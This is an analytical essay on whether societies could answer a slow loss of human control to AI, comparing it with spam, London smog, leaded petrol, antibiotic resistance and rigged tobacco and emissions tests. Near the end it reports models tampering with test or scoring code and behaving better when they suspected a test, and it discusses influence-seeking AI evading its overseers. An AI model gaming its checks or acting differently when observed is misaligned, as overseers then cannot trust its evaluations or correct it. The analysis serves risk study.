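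Spammers now use AI to write their messages. In 2025, researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda, a company that sells email filters, to study malicious messages that its products had caught. They estimated that by April of that year AI had written about half of the spam, but only 14% of the business email compromise messages. Both numbers are approximate because software that detects AI writing makes mistakes. Since the sample contained only caught messages, the study doesn't show whether AI helps spam get past filters. It could in principle, because AI makes it easy to write a different and convincing message for each recipient, which removes some of the repetition that filters look for.

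Reiley and Rao note that fighting spam also helped to concentrate email in a few companies, because prevention costs less per user for a large provider. A provider with hundreds of millions of accounts can notice the same message arriving in thousands of them, while a small firm running its own server sees only its own mail. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began to require bulk senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, offer an easy way to unsubscribe from marketing mail, and keep spam complaints low. Google applies the strictest rules to anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Microsoft introduced similar requirements for its consumer mail service in 2025. Most senders had to comply in practice, because so many of the people they wanted to reach used these services.

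These rules are probably good for users. They also mean that a few companies now set much of the policy for a system that once had no centre, and that automated filters decide which messages billions of people see. Hardly anyone minds, and this is clearly not a catastrophe. But spam is an imperfect example of societies resisting a gradual loss of control, because the remedy itself involved a small loss of control.

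### Why the defences held

Spam is an adversarial harm because spammers adapt to defeat remedies, yet defenders still coped with it. This is strong evidence that a remedy can work even when somebody has a reason to defeat it. How far this applies to slow AI failure depends on whether the conditions that helped the defenders would hold in that case too.

People who received spam saw the harm at once, because their inboxes were full of advertisements for pills. Some of the damage from a gradual AI failure would be just as obvious. A lorry driver who lost his wages, for example, would know it that week. The drivers' later loss of political influence would be harder to notice, because it would have no clear date or obvious victim and rising incomes could hide it.

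Users also helped providers identify spam. Each time someone presses the "report spam" button, the provider gets another example to learn from. These reports are an unusually close proxy for the real goal, because spam is more or less whatever the recipient did not want, and the recipient is the best judge of that. The residents in the town example could report that nobody had answered their call, and such reports might improve the police system a good deal. But they could not easily identify a law that had reduced their influence, and if Christiano is right, thoughtful people would disagree about which laws had done so. Evidence against spammers also came from other sources, such as the test purchases researchers used to trace the banks. Someone might devise a similar test for lost influence, such as checking whether officials still change a policy when most citizens object to it, but it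 would be slower than pressing a button and its results would be easier to dispute.

Defenders could block spam at delivery, because every message has to pass through the recipient's mail provider before anyone reads it, wherever it was sent from. They could also block payments, because spammers needed Visa and Mastercard to sell to most Western customers. A gradual AI failure would have some similar points of control. Governments decide whether driverless lorries may use public roads, and councils sign the contracts for police software. But a safety inspector will approve the lorries if they are safe, and nobody has the job of checking how they affect the drivers' political influence. Much of the change would also happen through ordinary hiring, shopping and friendship, where no authority controls which AI people choose to use.

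Mistakes in spam filtering usually did little harm and were easy to reverse. If a filter puts a wanted message in the spam folder, the user can usually move it back, and the correction improves the filter. Providers could try many rules, keep the good ones and drop the rest within days. A town could experiment with its police system similarly, for instance by putting people back on the phones for a month. A country that restricted AI across its whole economy would have to wait years to learn whether the restriction had helped, and according to Christiano, it would fall behind other countries in the meantime. It could make far fewer attempts than Gmail's engineers did.

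Finally, spammers had almost no influence over the people who built the filters. They did not employ the engineers, and they caused mail providers to lose money. The CAN-SPAM Act partly shows what happens when senders do have influence. Lawful marketers supported a rule that let them email people who had never asked to hear from them. In a gradual AI failure, the firms that gain from replacing people would have much more influence than those marketers had, and a government that lived on taxes from AI profits would need to restrict its main source of income.

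## How long societies took to answer pollution and other slow harms

Pollution, like many slow harms, often does its damage years after the cause, and the people it hurts can't easily tell what hurt them. That makes it a harder test of whether societies find remedies in time than spam, which everyone with an inbox could see. For the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), specialists in various hazards dated the first warnings and traced how people responded. Similar dates for five well-known harms give some idea of how long a response can take.

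### Coal smoke in London

People complained about London's coal smoke for centuries before anyone did much about it. According to The Victorian Web, King Edward I banned the burning of sea coal in 1306. In 1661 the diarist John Evelyn blamed the smoke for the city's coughs and consumption. Smith's *John Evelyn and London Air* credits him with correctly identifying the cause and proposing a plan that would have met some of the aims of the law Parliament passed nearly 300 years later.

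Smoke laws existed from the 1840s onwards, but they were weak. Mosley's *Clearing the air* explains that fines were tiny and that factory owners had to do only what they thought they could reasonably afford. The laws also left out home fires, which produced more than half of the smoke in city air. Bronchitis, which smoke made worse, became England's most common cause of death, killing 50,000 to 70,000 people a year by 1900. But smoking chimneys also meant work, and the chairman of a Manchester cotton company proudly called smoke the "incense of industry". Most families liked their coal fires and could not afford to heat their homes with gas or electricity. Governments thought interfering would win them few votes.

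In December 1952, cold, still weather trapped smoke over London for five days. The official toll of about 4,000 deaths left out people who died in the following weeks, whose deaths officials attributed to influenza. Later research suggests a total of around 12,000. The government at first preferred to call the smog a natural disaster, and did not appoint a committee of inquiry, under the industrialist Hugh Beaver, until July 1953. According to HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, campaigners had been proposing the committee's remedies for almost a century. Ministers introduced their own bill only after a backbench MP had introduced one. The resulting Clean Air Act of 1956 let councils declare areas where households could burn only smokeless fuel, and offered grants towards the cost of new heating.

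Beaver's committee expected smoke control to take 10 to 15 years. Mosley reports that by 1970 only 12 of some 325 councils in the worst areas had finished. Smokeless fuel ran short. The cost of converting a home rose from an estimated £10 to £70, and miners, who received coal as part of their pay, did not want to give it up. After another smog killed about 700 Londoners in 1962, Parliament passed a second Act in 1968 to deal with councils that were still stalling. London finished in 1980 and Greater Manchester in 1990.

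The law contributed to the cleaner air, but some of the improvement would have happened without it. The Mayor of London's *70 years since the great London smog* (2022) attributes the steep fall in smoke and sulphur dioxide from the mid-1960s to cleaner fuels such as gas, the closure or relocation of power stations, and the decline of heavy industry.

The disaster that led to the law was also only a small part of the harm. In *London Fog*, Hanlon (2018) compared a century of weekly death records with the dates of fogs, which held smoke near the ground. He estimates that fogs between 1866 and 1965 killed just over 39,000 Londoners within four weeks of exposure and about 78,000 more over the following year, though he is less sure of the second figure. Neither number includes deaths from ordinary smoky days. In *The truth about London's killer fog*, Thorsheim writes that year-round pollution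 killed thousands more people annually than disasters like the one in 1952, which people at the time largely overlooked.

Londoners may still be overlooking the harm from air pollution. Few remember 2019 as a year of disaster, yet the Mayor of London estimates that the city's air pollution, by then mostly from traffic, caused around 4,000 deaths that year. The official toll of the Great Smog was also around 4,000, though the two figures come from different methods and are only roughly comparable.

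### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, General Motors found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. The compound did both sudden and slow harm, and the two kinds of harm drew very different responses (Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*).

The sudden harm from leaded petrol came in October 1924, when a worker at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey began hallucinating and died within days. Four colleagues died over the next five days, and another 35 had severe symptoms. Newspapers covered the deaths heavily, and New York State banned the fuel. The following May, about seven months after the first death, the manufacturer suspended sales while a committee of scientists looked into the risks.

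Leaded petrol caused slow harm through its exhaust, which contained lead dust that damages children's brains at levels too low to cause obvious symptoms. A chemist warned the US Public Health Service about the dust in 1922. At a government conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson correctly predicted that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government recognised the danger. A committee studied 252 people for seven months, found no good grounds for a ban, and urged the government to keep investigating. The Public Health Service never did, and for the next 40 years the industry paid for all the research on the additive.

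Much of that research had little chance of detecting the harm. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading toxicologist, compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant, and later studied farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City. He found lead in all of them and concluded that it was natural in the body and harmless at those levels. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson objected that a level of lead could be common without being natural. He had measured lead in Greenland ice and ancient mummies, and calculated that modern people carried hundreds of times as much as their pre-industrial ancestors.

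Patterson could still find ice samples from before the pollution began. For a loss of human influence to AI, the closest equivalent would be old surveys and records of how governments responded to voters.

Lead came out of petrol partly by luck. General Motors planned to fit catalytic converters to its cars to comply with the US Clean Air Act of 1970, and lead ruins converters. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a separate rule on health grounds, in case somebody found a converter that lead did not damage. They issued one in 1973, and it survived a court battle with the manufacturers. West Germany had limited lead in 1972, but lead-free petrol became European policy only in 1985, when British concern about children's health happened to coincide with German demand for converters to protect dying forests. Nigel Haigh, who contributed this part of the history to Needleman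 and Gee's chapter, wonders what would have happened if someone had invented a converter that tolerated lead.

Removing lead from petrol worked well once governments acted. The average American child's blood lead level fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991. Manufacturers also removed lead from food cans and household paint in these years, so the change in petrol was not the only cause of the fall. Most of the damage to children who had already absorbed lead was permanent.

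### Ozone, cars and the climate

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened it to require rich countries to stop nearly all CFC production by 1996. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so scientists do not expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

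This was the quickest of the five responses and the one that best supports optimism. Americans gave up CFC sprays because scientists predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Brighton Journal's *70 years on from the killer smog and what we know now* presents the Montreal Protocol as a model of fast action based on strong science. But the conditions were unusually favourable. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. Scientists could also measure ozone directly.

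Each car crash is sudden, but the total harm from unsafe cars built up slowly, a few deaths at a time. In 1942 Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash, published a study of people who had lived through falls from great heights. It showed that a body can withstand enormous force if something spreads the force out, so better design could make many crashes survivable. Carmakers mostly blamed drivers instead. Congress did not pass the first national car safety law until 1966, a year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* and a few months after news broke that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate him. By the mid-1980s, Americans were dying on the roads at less than half the 1966 rate per mile driven. The law does not explain the whole decline, because the rate had been falling for most of the century, partly thanks to better roads.

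Climate change is the unresolved case. In 1965, scientific advisers warned President Lyndon Johnson that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could noticeably change the climate by 2000. Governments agreed on the first binding limits in Kyoto in 1997, but only for rich countries, and the United States never ratified them. The response has achieved something, as Britain has roughly halved its emissions since 1990 and solar power has become cheap. But worldwide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 50% higher than in 1990. They are hard to cut because almost everyone produces them, most of the economy runs on fossil fuels, and a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost while the whole world shares the benefit.

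Only a few companies make the most capable AI systems, just as only a few made CFCs. In most other ways, a slow AI failure would be more like climate change. Millions of firms would depend on the technology, and there would be no cheap substitute that does the same work while keeping people in their jobs.

### The delays compared

| Harm | First credible warning | First binding action | When the harm had fallen substantially | Damage in the meantime |
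|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal smoke in London | 1661 | 1840s for factories, 1956 for home fires | About 1980, when the city finished its smoke control programme, according to Mosley | Just over 39,000 deaths soon after fogs, 1866–1965, on Hanlon's estimate |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1972 in West Germany, 1973 in the United States | By 1991, when American children's blood lead was down by three quarters, on Needleman and Gee's figures | About 200,000 tonnes of lead a year from American cars at the peak |
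| CFCs and ozone | 1974 | 1978 for American sprays, 1987 for the treaty | 1996 for production in rich countries; the ozone layer is still recovering | A hole over Antarctica nearly every spring since the early 1980s |
| Unsafe cars in the United States | 1942 | 1966 | Mid-1980s | Over 800,000 road deaths, 1942–1966, only some of which safer cars would have prevented |
| Climate change | 1965 | 1997 | Not yet | Carbon dioxide up from about 320 to over 420 parts per million |

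Several of these dates are debatable. The climate row could start in 1896, when the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that burning coal would warm the planet, although he expected this to take many centuries and welcomed the prospect. The London row could start with the first anti-smoke societies in the 1840s. The table leaves out the law of 1306 because a binding law may have no effect.

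The time from the first warning to a substantial fall was 22 years for CFC production, about 40 for cars and about 70 for lead. Coal smoke took more than 300 years, or about 140 counting from the anti-smoke societies. If a slow AI failure took 30 years from the first warning, only the CFC response, of these four, would have been quick enough.

### Whether slowness helped

People in London mostly did not use the time that gradual air pollution gave them, contrary to what the argument from slowness would lead us to expect. A century of campaigning produced only weak laws, until five days of smog led to a strong one within four years. Progress under that law then slowed until the smog of 1962. In the United States, tens of thousands of people died on the roads every year, but Congress passed a safety law only after a bestselling book and a scandal. The ozone hole probably sped up the Montreal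 Protocol too.

Lead is a partial exception. The shock of 1924 brought quick bans that did not last, and the inquiry that followed reassured people for decades. Lasting limits came half a century later, without any new disaster. A shock is therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary for a lasting remedy, though the catalytic converter happened to help bring about the limits on lead.

A cheap substitute helped only if somebody stood to gain from selling it. Engineers knew in the 1920s that alcohol would stop engines from knocking. Midgley had praised it in 1921, but Needleman and Gee's chapter recounts that he and his employer denied any alternative existed once they had a financial stake in lead. Clear measurement also helped, provided that officials chose the measure honestly. In 1982 the British government set its action level for blood lead at 25 micrograms per decilitre, after a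 survey had shown that the vast majority of people were already below it. The police system had the same fault, though there it lay in software rather than with officials.

The slow years did help in one way, because a few people worked on these problems long before most others wanted them solved. In 1936 Charles Gandy, who chaired the National Smoke Abatement Society, came up with the smokeless zones that Parliament adopted 20 years later, so a policy was ready when the smog finally made ministers look for one. Patterson's work on lead similarly gave the US Senate an independent witness when it began to ask questions in 1966. This early work counts against Davidson's suggestion that work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

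### The cases missing from the list

People who want to show that societies adapt tend to mention smog and the ozone layer because those cases ended well. This selection problem makes such examples almost useless for estimating how often slow harms get solved. Suppose societies face 100 slow harms. A historian who writes only about the solved ones will have 90 success stories if societies solve 90 and 30 if they solve 30, but someone who reads five of those stories cannot tell how many harms were solved.

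Many cases ended badly. From the 1960s, Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea in order to grow cotton, and the sea shrank visibly for decades until most of it was gone. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992, only after the stock had collapsed, even though it was a rich democracy with government scientists whose job was to estimate the number of cod. The fishery did not reopen commercially until 2024, and then only on a small scale.

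Societies that failed altogether are even less likely to appear in a list of precedents. The Norse settlements in Greenland died out in the fifteenth century, and historians still disagree about why, partly because the settlers left no account of it. A catastrophe that ended human control everywhere could not appear at all, because nobody making the list could belong to a civilisation that had already suffered one.

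The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) has a bias in the other direction. It aims to show how damaging it can be to neglect precaution, so it gathers warnings that people ignored. Harms that regulators prevented don't suit that purpose. For example, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the sedative thalidomide in 1960, which spared most American families the birth defects it caused elsewhere. Hindsight also makes early warnings look more reliable than they were. Historians remember Evelyn and Henderson because they were right, but few people now remember equally confident warnings about things that turned out to be harmless.

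A fairer test would choose the harms before anyone knew how they would turn out. American air pollution comes close. In the 1970s the EPA set national limits for half a dozen common pollutants, including sulphur dioxide, soot and eventually lead. Levels of all of them have since fallen, most by a great deal, while the economy has grown several times larger.

Optimists can therefore reasonably reply to the selection problem that rich societies have often reduced large harms once they recognised them. Doing so can also cost less than people fear. Companies and governments expected the German lead limits to be expensive, but the effect on the wider economy seems to have been insignificant, according to an account in Needleman and Gee's chapter.

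The reply is probably true, but it applies only after people have recognised the harm, which took about 40 years with lead. Recognition is also not always enough, since almost every government accepts that climate change is harmful and the harm is still growing. The record supports little more than "often", because nobody has a complete list of slow harms from which to calculate a percentage.

The European Environment Agency also gives a reason to expect new harms to be harder to address than old ones. It argues that industries are introducing new technologies ever faster, with limited understanding of their possible effects. Slow AI failure would add a difficulty that none of the five cases had, because people would be losing the influence they could use to demand a response. Londoners in 1952 still had newspapers, and MPs who needed their votes, and they used both to get the Clean Air Act.

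## Why it matters whether the source of harm fights back

After the Clean Air Act made Londoners switch to smokeless fuel, people could stop worrying about a chimney once it was clean, because smoke can't adapt to a law. Spammers, however, kept finding ways round the filters, so mail providers have to keep working on spam indefinitely.

A harm is *adversarial* if its source changes its behaviour to defeat the remedy, and *passive* otherwise. Passive harms can still change. Londoners burned more coal in a cold winter, for example, but the Act did not cause the cold. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) makes this distinction for spam filters. Some filters can learn from mail that changes over time, but they do not allow for change that is "a function of the classifier itself", meaning change that the filter causes.

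A source of harm is adversarial if the remedy affects it and it does better by evading the remedy than by yielding to it, whether or not it understands what is happening. This matters more the faster the source adjusts. A law may have almost no effect on a source that can get around it in a day, but a source that needs a century to do so is passive for most practical purposes.

In the 1950s the mathematician Norbert Wiener drew much the same distinction in *Cybernetics and Society*, using two devils. The "Augustinian" devil is the disorder of nature, which can be very hard to understand but does not change its methods once somebody has worked them out. The "Manichaean" devil is an opponent who hides his methods and changes them when he sees that someone is close to discovering them. A physicist has "all the time in the world" for his experiments because nature does not adapt to what he does.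 He can fail repeatedly and still succeed on his best day, whereas a chess player can lose a game through one mistake.

Slow failure gives societies more time to adapt, but if the source of harm fights back, it gets more time too. The argument from slowness tends to leave this out by putting societies in the position of a physicist, who can only benefit from extra time because nature doesn't fight back.

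### How long a remedy lasts

Suppose a new defence works for A days before the source finds a way round it, and the defender then takes D days to restore protection. Over many rounds, the share of the time during which people are safe is

A ÷ (A + D)

If an attacker takes 30 days to evade each defence and the defender takes one day to restore protection, protection holds for 30 days out of 31, or 97% of the time. If those times are swapped, it holds for 3% of the time. A passive harm doesn't adapt to the defence, so once the first remedy works, protection holds all the time.

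This model is only an illustration, but it shows that a slow decline can contain very fast evasion, which is easy to overlook when arguing from slowness. In the case of the town's police system, suppose the council needs 18 months to notice a problem, agree on a better measure and install it, and the system needs one month of further training to find a way of scoring well on the new measure without making anyone safer. The council gets one good month in every 19. Over a 30-year decline, it has time for about 19 repairs, which together protect the town for only about 19 months.

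Real defences rarely fail all at once, and defenders can run several together. They can also prepare the next one before the current one fails, which brings D close to zero even if each defence takes years to build. But a source of harm may get quicker at getting past defences with practice.

### The filter and the spammer as a game

Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer can alter a message to disguise it, but each alteration involves some loss, and he gains only if the message gets through. He therefore looks for the disguise that works with the smallest loss, and gives up if that loss would exceed what the message is worth to him. This limits evasion, since he gains nothing by disguising a message so heavily that it no longer sells his product.

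They tested the idea on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, of which 481 were spam. In the simplest version, the spammer could only add words. He gained 20 points for getting a message through and lost one for each word he added, so he could add up to 20 words without a net loss. An ordinary Bayesian filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when the spammer added nothing. When he added the words that looked most innocent, it missed all 481.

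Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that took the spammer's strategy into account. For each message that looked innocent, it identified the spam messages that a clever spammer would have turned into exactly that one, and included their probability in its calculation. This filter missed 93 spam messages, no more than the ordinary filter had missed before the spammer adapted. It also blocked no wanted messages, while the ordinary filter had blocked two. When the spammer could replace words with synonyms, the new filter missed 164 spam messages, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter.

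As the spammer and the filter kept adapting to each other, the filter's results swung between two levels for as long as the experiment ran. Once the spammer had used innocent words, they stopped counting as signs of legitimate email, so he dropped them. They then began to count again, and he went back to them.

The results favour the defender more than real life would. Each side knew the other's costs, and the spammer knew exactly how the original filter worked and had not tampered with the examples it learned from. In the repeated game, he also kept treating the defender as an ordinary Bayesian filter. Dalvi and colleagues thought that people would always have to step in regularly, because real adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable. Still, the experiment shows how much a defender can gain by planning for the opponent's next move rather than waiting for it.

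### Antibiotic resistance

Bacteria are clearly adversarial under this definition, even though they have no intentions. An antibiotic kills the vulnerable bacteria, and any resistant ones survive and multiply. *Germs Develop Antibiotic Resistance*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, dates the release of penicillin to 1941 and the first resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* to 1942. Most samples of this bacterium in British hospitals were resistant within six years of the drug's introduction.

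The time between a drug's release and the appearance of resistance to it varies a great deal. CDC's *About Antibiotic Resistance* dates resistance to methicillin to 1960, the year the drug was released, but gonorrhoea resistant to azithromycin appeared 31 years after that drug came out. Resistance to the antifungal fluconazole appeared in 1988, two years before American regulators approved the drug.

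The Hippocratic Post, a medical news site, reports that resistance to most new antibiotics appears two to three years after they reach the market, and that bringing a candidate from preclinical to clinical stages takes 10 to 15 years. Using the midpoints in the simple model, the time to resistance (A) is 2.5 years and the development time (D) is 12.5 years, so protection would hold only 17% of the time if researchers started each drug after the last one failed.

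In practice, drug developers work on many drugs at once. Only one candidate in 15 reaches patients, so they would need to start about six a year to get a new drug every two and a half years. For new classes of antibiotic, the rate is one in 30, so they would need to start about twelve a year. In the model, a drug also becomes useless on the day resistance appears. In reality, it can keep saving lives for decades, because most infections are still vulnerable to it.

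Still, bacteria are becoming more resistant to antibiotics. The Pan American Health Organization's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025) reports that one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 resisted antibiotic treatment. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose for over 40% of the antibiotics that the World Health Organization (WHO) monitored. WHO welcomes recent new antibiotics but says they are not enough to catch up with resistance.

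Vaccines have held up much better than drugs against germs that evolve. Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, point out that most human vaccines have kept working for decades or longer, and that no strain of smallpox ever evolved that could spread among vaccinated people. One reason they give is that a vaccine usually acts before an infection has grown, when there are few germs and so few mutants. The other is that a vaccine prompts the body to attack many parts of the germ at once, whereas a drug often blocks a single chemical step. If one germ in a million can survive one line of attack, and one in a million can survive another, then only one in a trillion can survive both, provided that the two kinds of resistance arise independently. Doctors treat HIV and tuberculosis with several drugs at once for the same reason.

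Vaccines against Marek's disease, which affects chickens, are an exception that supports their explanation. The vaccines kept the birds from getting ill but did not stop the virus from multiplying inside them and spreading. This gave the virus many chances to evolve in vaccinated birds, and it evolved to overcome two generations of vaccine. The town council made a similar mistake when it repaired its crime score but left in place the system that was gaming the score.

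### Tobacco and lead

Cigarette tar and lead are passive substances, but companies made money from products that contained them and fought attempts to limit the harm. The fight over tar was partly about how it was measured. From 1966 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) allowed companies to advertise tar figures from a standard smoking machine. The FTC later explained that the machine, unlike people, smoked every brand the same way. Many smokers of "light" cigarettes took deeper or more frequent puffs, and some accidentally covered the tiny filter holes that diluted the smoke.

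Manufacturers could also design cigarettes to get low readings from the machine. According to the National Cancer Institute (2001), the last few puffs of a cigarette deliver more tar than the first few, so a cigarette that burns faster and loses only its last puff can score much lower. The test never required anyone to record the number of puffs. The Barclay cigarette officially contained 1 milligram of tar, but its air vents came out close to the smoker's lips, where a person could block them (*FTC v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1983).

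The FTC withdrew its guidance in 2008, after 42 years. Leibowitz (2008), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Leibowitz*, accused the companies of advertising the tar and nicotine figures while knowing smokers would not get less of either. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an American pressure group, says the industry designed cigarettes to undermine the test. Smokers also helped undermine it, but only because they wanted their usual amount of nicotine.

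The lead industry, by contrast, delayed a remedy for decades by paying for nearly all the research, but the remedy kept working once governments had imposed it. Chemists can test petrol for lead directly, so refiners had little room to obey the rule while defeating its purpose. An industry that fights regulation can therefore make a passive harm last much longer without making it adversarial in the sense that matters for the model. Its resistance delays the first remedy but may not affect how long that remedy lasts.

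Polluters can become adversaries when regulators rely on a test that only approximates real conditions. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Wiener had warned that scientists' habit of treating nature as an honourable enemy could make them "the dupe of unprincipled people in war and in politics". Testers who assume that a car's emissions will be the same on the road as in the laboratory make roughly this mistake.

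### Feeds that maximise engagement

Social media feeds are harder to classify. Platforms train software to choose posts that keep people reading, commenting or sharing. Suppose a platform finds that angry political posts are making its users miserable, and sets the software to show fewer of them. If angry posts about celebrities hold people's attention just as well, further training will favour those, and users will be about as miserable as before. The software is adversarial, even though it isn't trying to defeat anyone, because it adjusts to the remedy in a way that brings back the harm.

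The people who write posts adjust as well. In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour posts that drew comments and shares from friends, saying this would be good for users' well-being. The Wall Street Journal later published internal documents in which staff warned that publishers and political parties were making their posts more sensational in response.

Unlike Gmail's engineers, who could not change what spammers wanted, Facebook's engineers can change what their own software maximises. But the platform earns its money from attention, so the change that would help users most might also be the most expensive.

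### Which kind slow AI failure would be

In the haulage example, the driverless lorries are about as passive as coal smoke and would stay off certain roads if a law required it. But their owners might lobby against the law, as the lead industry lobbied against limits on lead, and look for ways to follow its wording while avoiding its purpose. Much of gradual disempowerment could work like this, with people resisting regulation on behalf of the companies that profit.

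Christiano's proxy-driven systems are more like the social media feed, since together they could obstruct a reform without any of them planning to. Suppose a law requires an official to review every decision a benefits system makes, and the agency scores the system on how quickly it settles cases. Training will favour whatever way of presenting cases gets officials to approve them fastest. Officials will still review every decision, but they will catch fewer and fewer errors. Many other systems may weaken other safeguards in the same way.

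Influence-seeking AI would be adversarial in Wiener's full sense, since it could work out what its overseers were looking for and change its behaviour accordingly. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano warns that a careless test for honest behaviour can make matters worse, because it teaches the system what to imitate. Suppressing such systems works only while the people or programs doing it understand more than the systems do.

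Christiano does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he sees some hope in how AI is developed. Developers gradually change systems that already do fairly well, so they might get one that roughly does what they want before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to improve its training score. But he thinks this advantage could disappear as systems became more capable, because a little more influence-seeking might then raise the score as much as a slightly better understanding of the task.

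AI systems already show some behaviour of this kind. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported that some models altered the tests or scoring code for a programming task instead of solving it. They also reported that some models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and that some of these models behaved better in those cases.

This evidence does not show that the models were seeking influence. A model that tampers with its score may only be optimising a measure, as the social media feed does. But recognising tests is worrying whatever the cause, because it lets a system behave differently when tested, which is how Volkswagen's cars passed. It is somewhat reassuring that evaluators caught the behaviour, often by reading what the models had written, though they cannot know how much they missed.

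### Whether spam is the better precedent

If slow AI failure is even partly adversarial, the history of pollution is too hopeful a guide to how long remedies last. Societies took decades to reduce the harm from CFCs, cars and lead, but the remedies mostly held. With an adversarial harm, the same decades might produce only the first of many remedies. Pollution is still useful evidence about how long people take to notice a harm and how hard an industry will fight, but spam is a better guide to what happens after the first remedy.

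An optimist can accept all this and reply that defenders often win even when the source of harm fights back. Mail providers made email usable, vaccination eradicated smallpox, and combinations of drugs turned HIV into a disease that people can live with. Each success suggests a way to deal with AI. Governments could act while AI systems have little influence, as a vaccine acts before an infection grows. They could use several unrelated checks, so that no single trick defeats them all. And they could try to make evasion not worthwhile, as researchers did when they helped cut spammers off from their banks.

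This reply is convincing for the proxy-driven systems, because training will favour doing the job properly if that is the only way to pass every check. It is less convincing for influence-seeking AI, which might do the job properly for years and stop only when the checks could no longer restrain it. Spammers could not wait in this way, because they earned nothing from messages they did not send.

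The reply also depends on defenders keeping up as AI gets faster. Suppose AI lets a source get round each defence ten times as quickly, so that A falls from 30 days to three. A mail provider that also uses AI might cut D from one day to a tenth of a day, and protection would still hold 97% of the time. A legislature that needs a year to pass each new law cannot speed up nearly as much, so its laws would go from working about 8% of the time to less than 1%.

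## How slow is slow enough

People can correct a decline only if they respond faster than it unfolds. Governments had half a century after the first warning about leaded petrol and still acted too late for millions of children. An email provider, by contrast, can sometimes deal with a new kind of spam in a day. Whether a gradual AI failure would be slow compared with society's response therefore depends as much on how quickly institutions act as on how quickly AI changes.

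### The adaptation cycle

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes adaptation as a cycle. People first identify and assess a risk, ideally by forecasting it, then look for possible responses and choose among them. Finally they carry out the chosen response and measure whether it works, and may then start again. In the paper, "adaptation" covers only changes in the rest of society, not limits on which AI systems developers build or release.

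One of their examples is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. They suggest that regulators could keep AI out of some important roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as drug companies must run trials before selling a medicine. Laws could require a person to approve some decisions, and an agency could have the power to remove a harmful AI system from a role such as running a company.

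Suppose a government suspects that automated benefits decisions are leaving claimants with no one to appeal to. Even if its first remedy works, fixing the problem might take six years: two to establish that this is happening, two to pass a law requiring human review, and two to train the reviewers and find out whether they catch any errors.

Bernardi and colleagues expect the cycle to be especially hard to run for AI. AI often contributes to harm much less directly than cigarettes contribute to lung disease, so the first step may take longer. Even a clear cause doesn't guarantee a quick response, since societies took decades to act on smoking after its effects were widely understood. Some risks also become harder to deal with if left alone, so a late start lengthens the response. Helping workers through the early stages of automation, for instance, is easier than restoring order after mass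 unemployment has made a country unstable.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a harm doubles every *d* years, and a working remedy arrives after *L* years. The delay contains L/d doublings, so by the time the remedy arrives the harm has grown by a factor of

2^(L/d)

| Doubling time (d) | Growth in a 2-year delay | Growth in a 6-year delay | Growth in a 12-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.15 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
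| 2 years | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 1 year | 4 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

Only the ratio of response time to doubling time matters. A society that takes six years to respond to a harm that doubles every year is in the same position as one that takes 60 years to respond to a harm that doubles every ten. Speeding up the response also helps much more when the harm grows quickly. Responding a year sooner halves the final harm if it doubles every year, but reduces it by only about 7% if it doubles every ten.

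This model is crude, most obviously because it ignores that harms level off. Suppose AI systems make 1% of the decisions in some field and people make the rest. A 64-fold increase would take AI's share to 64%, but growth usually slows as fewer decisions are left to take over. On a standard S-shaped curve, the ratio of AI decisions to human ones grows 64-fold instead, from 1:99 to 64:99, which gives AI a share of about 39%. If AI had started with 10%, the same increase in the ratio would take its share to about 88%. Levelling off helps, but not enough to make a six-year delay safe when the doubling time is one year.

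The doubling time may also change over time, and nobody knows what it would be for a loss of human influence. People who use the formula have to use a doubling time that researchers have measured for something else, such as AI capability, which is not the same as harm.

### Measured speeds

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long a human expert would take. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and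 that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

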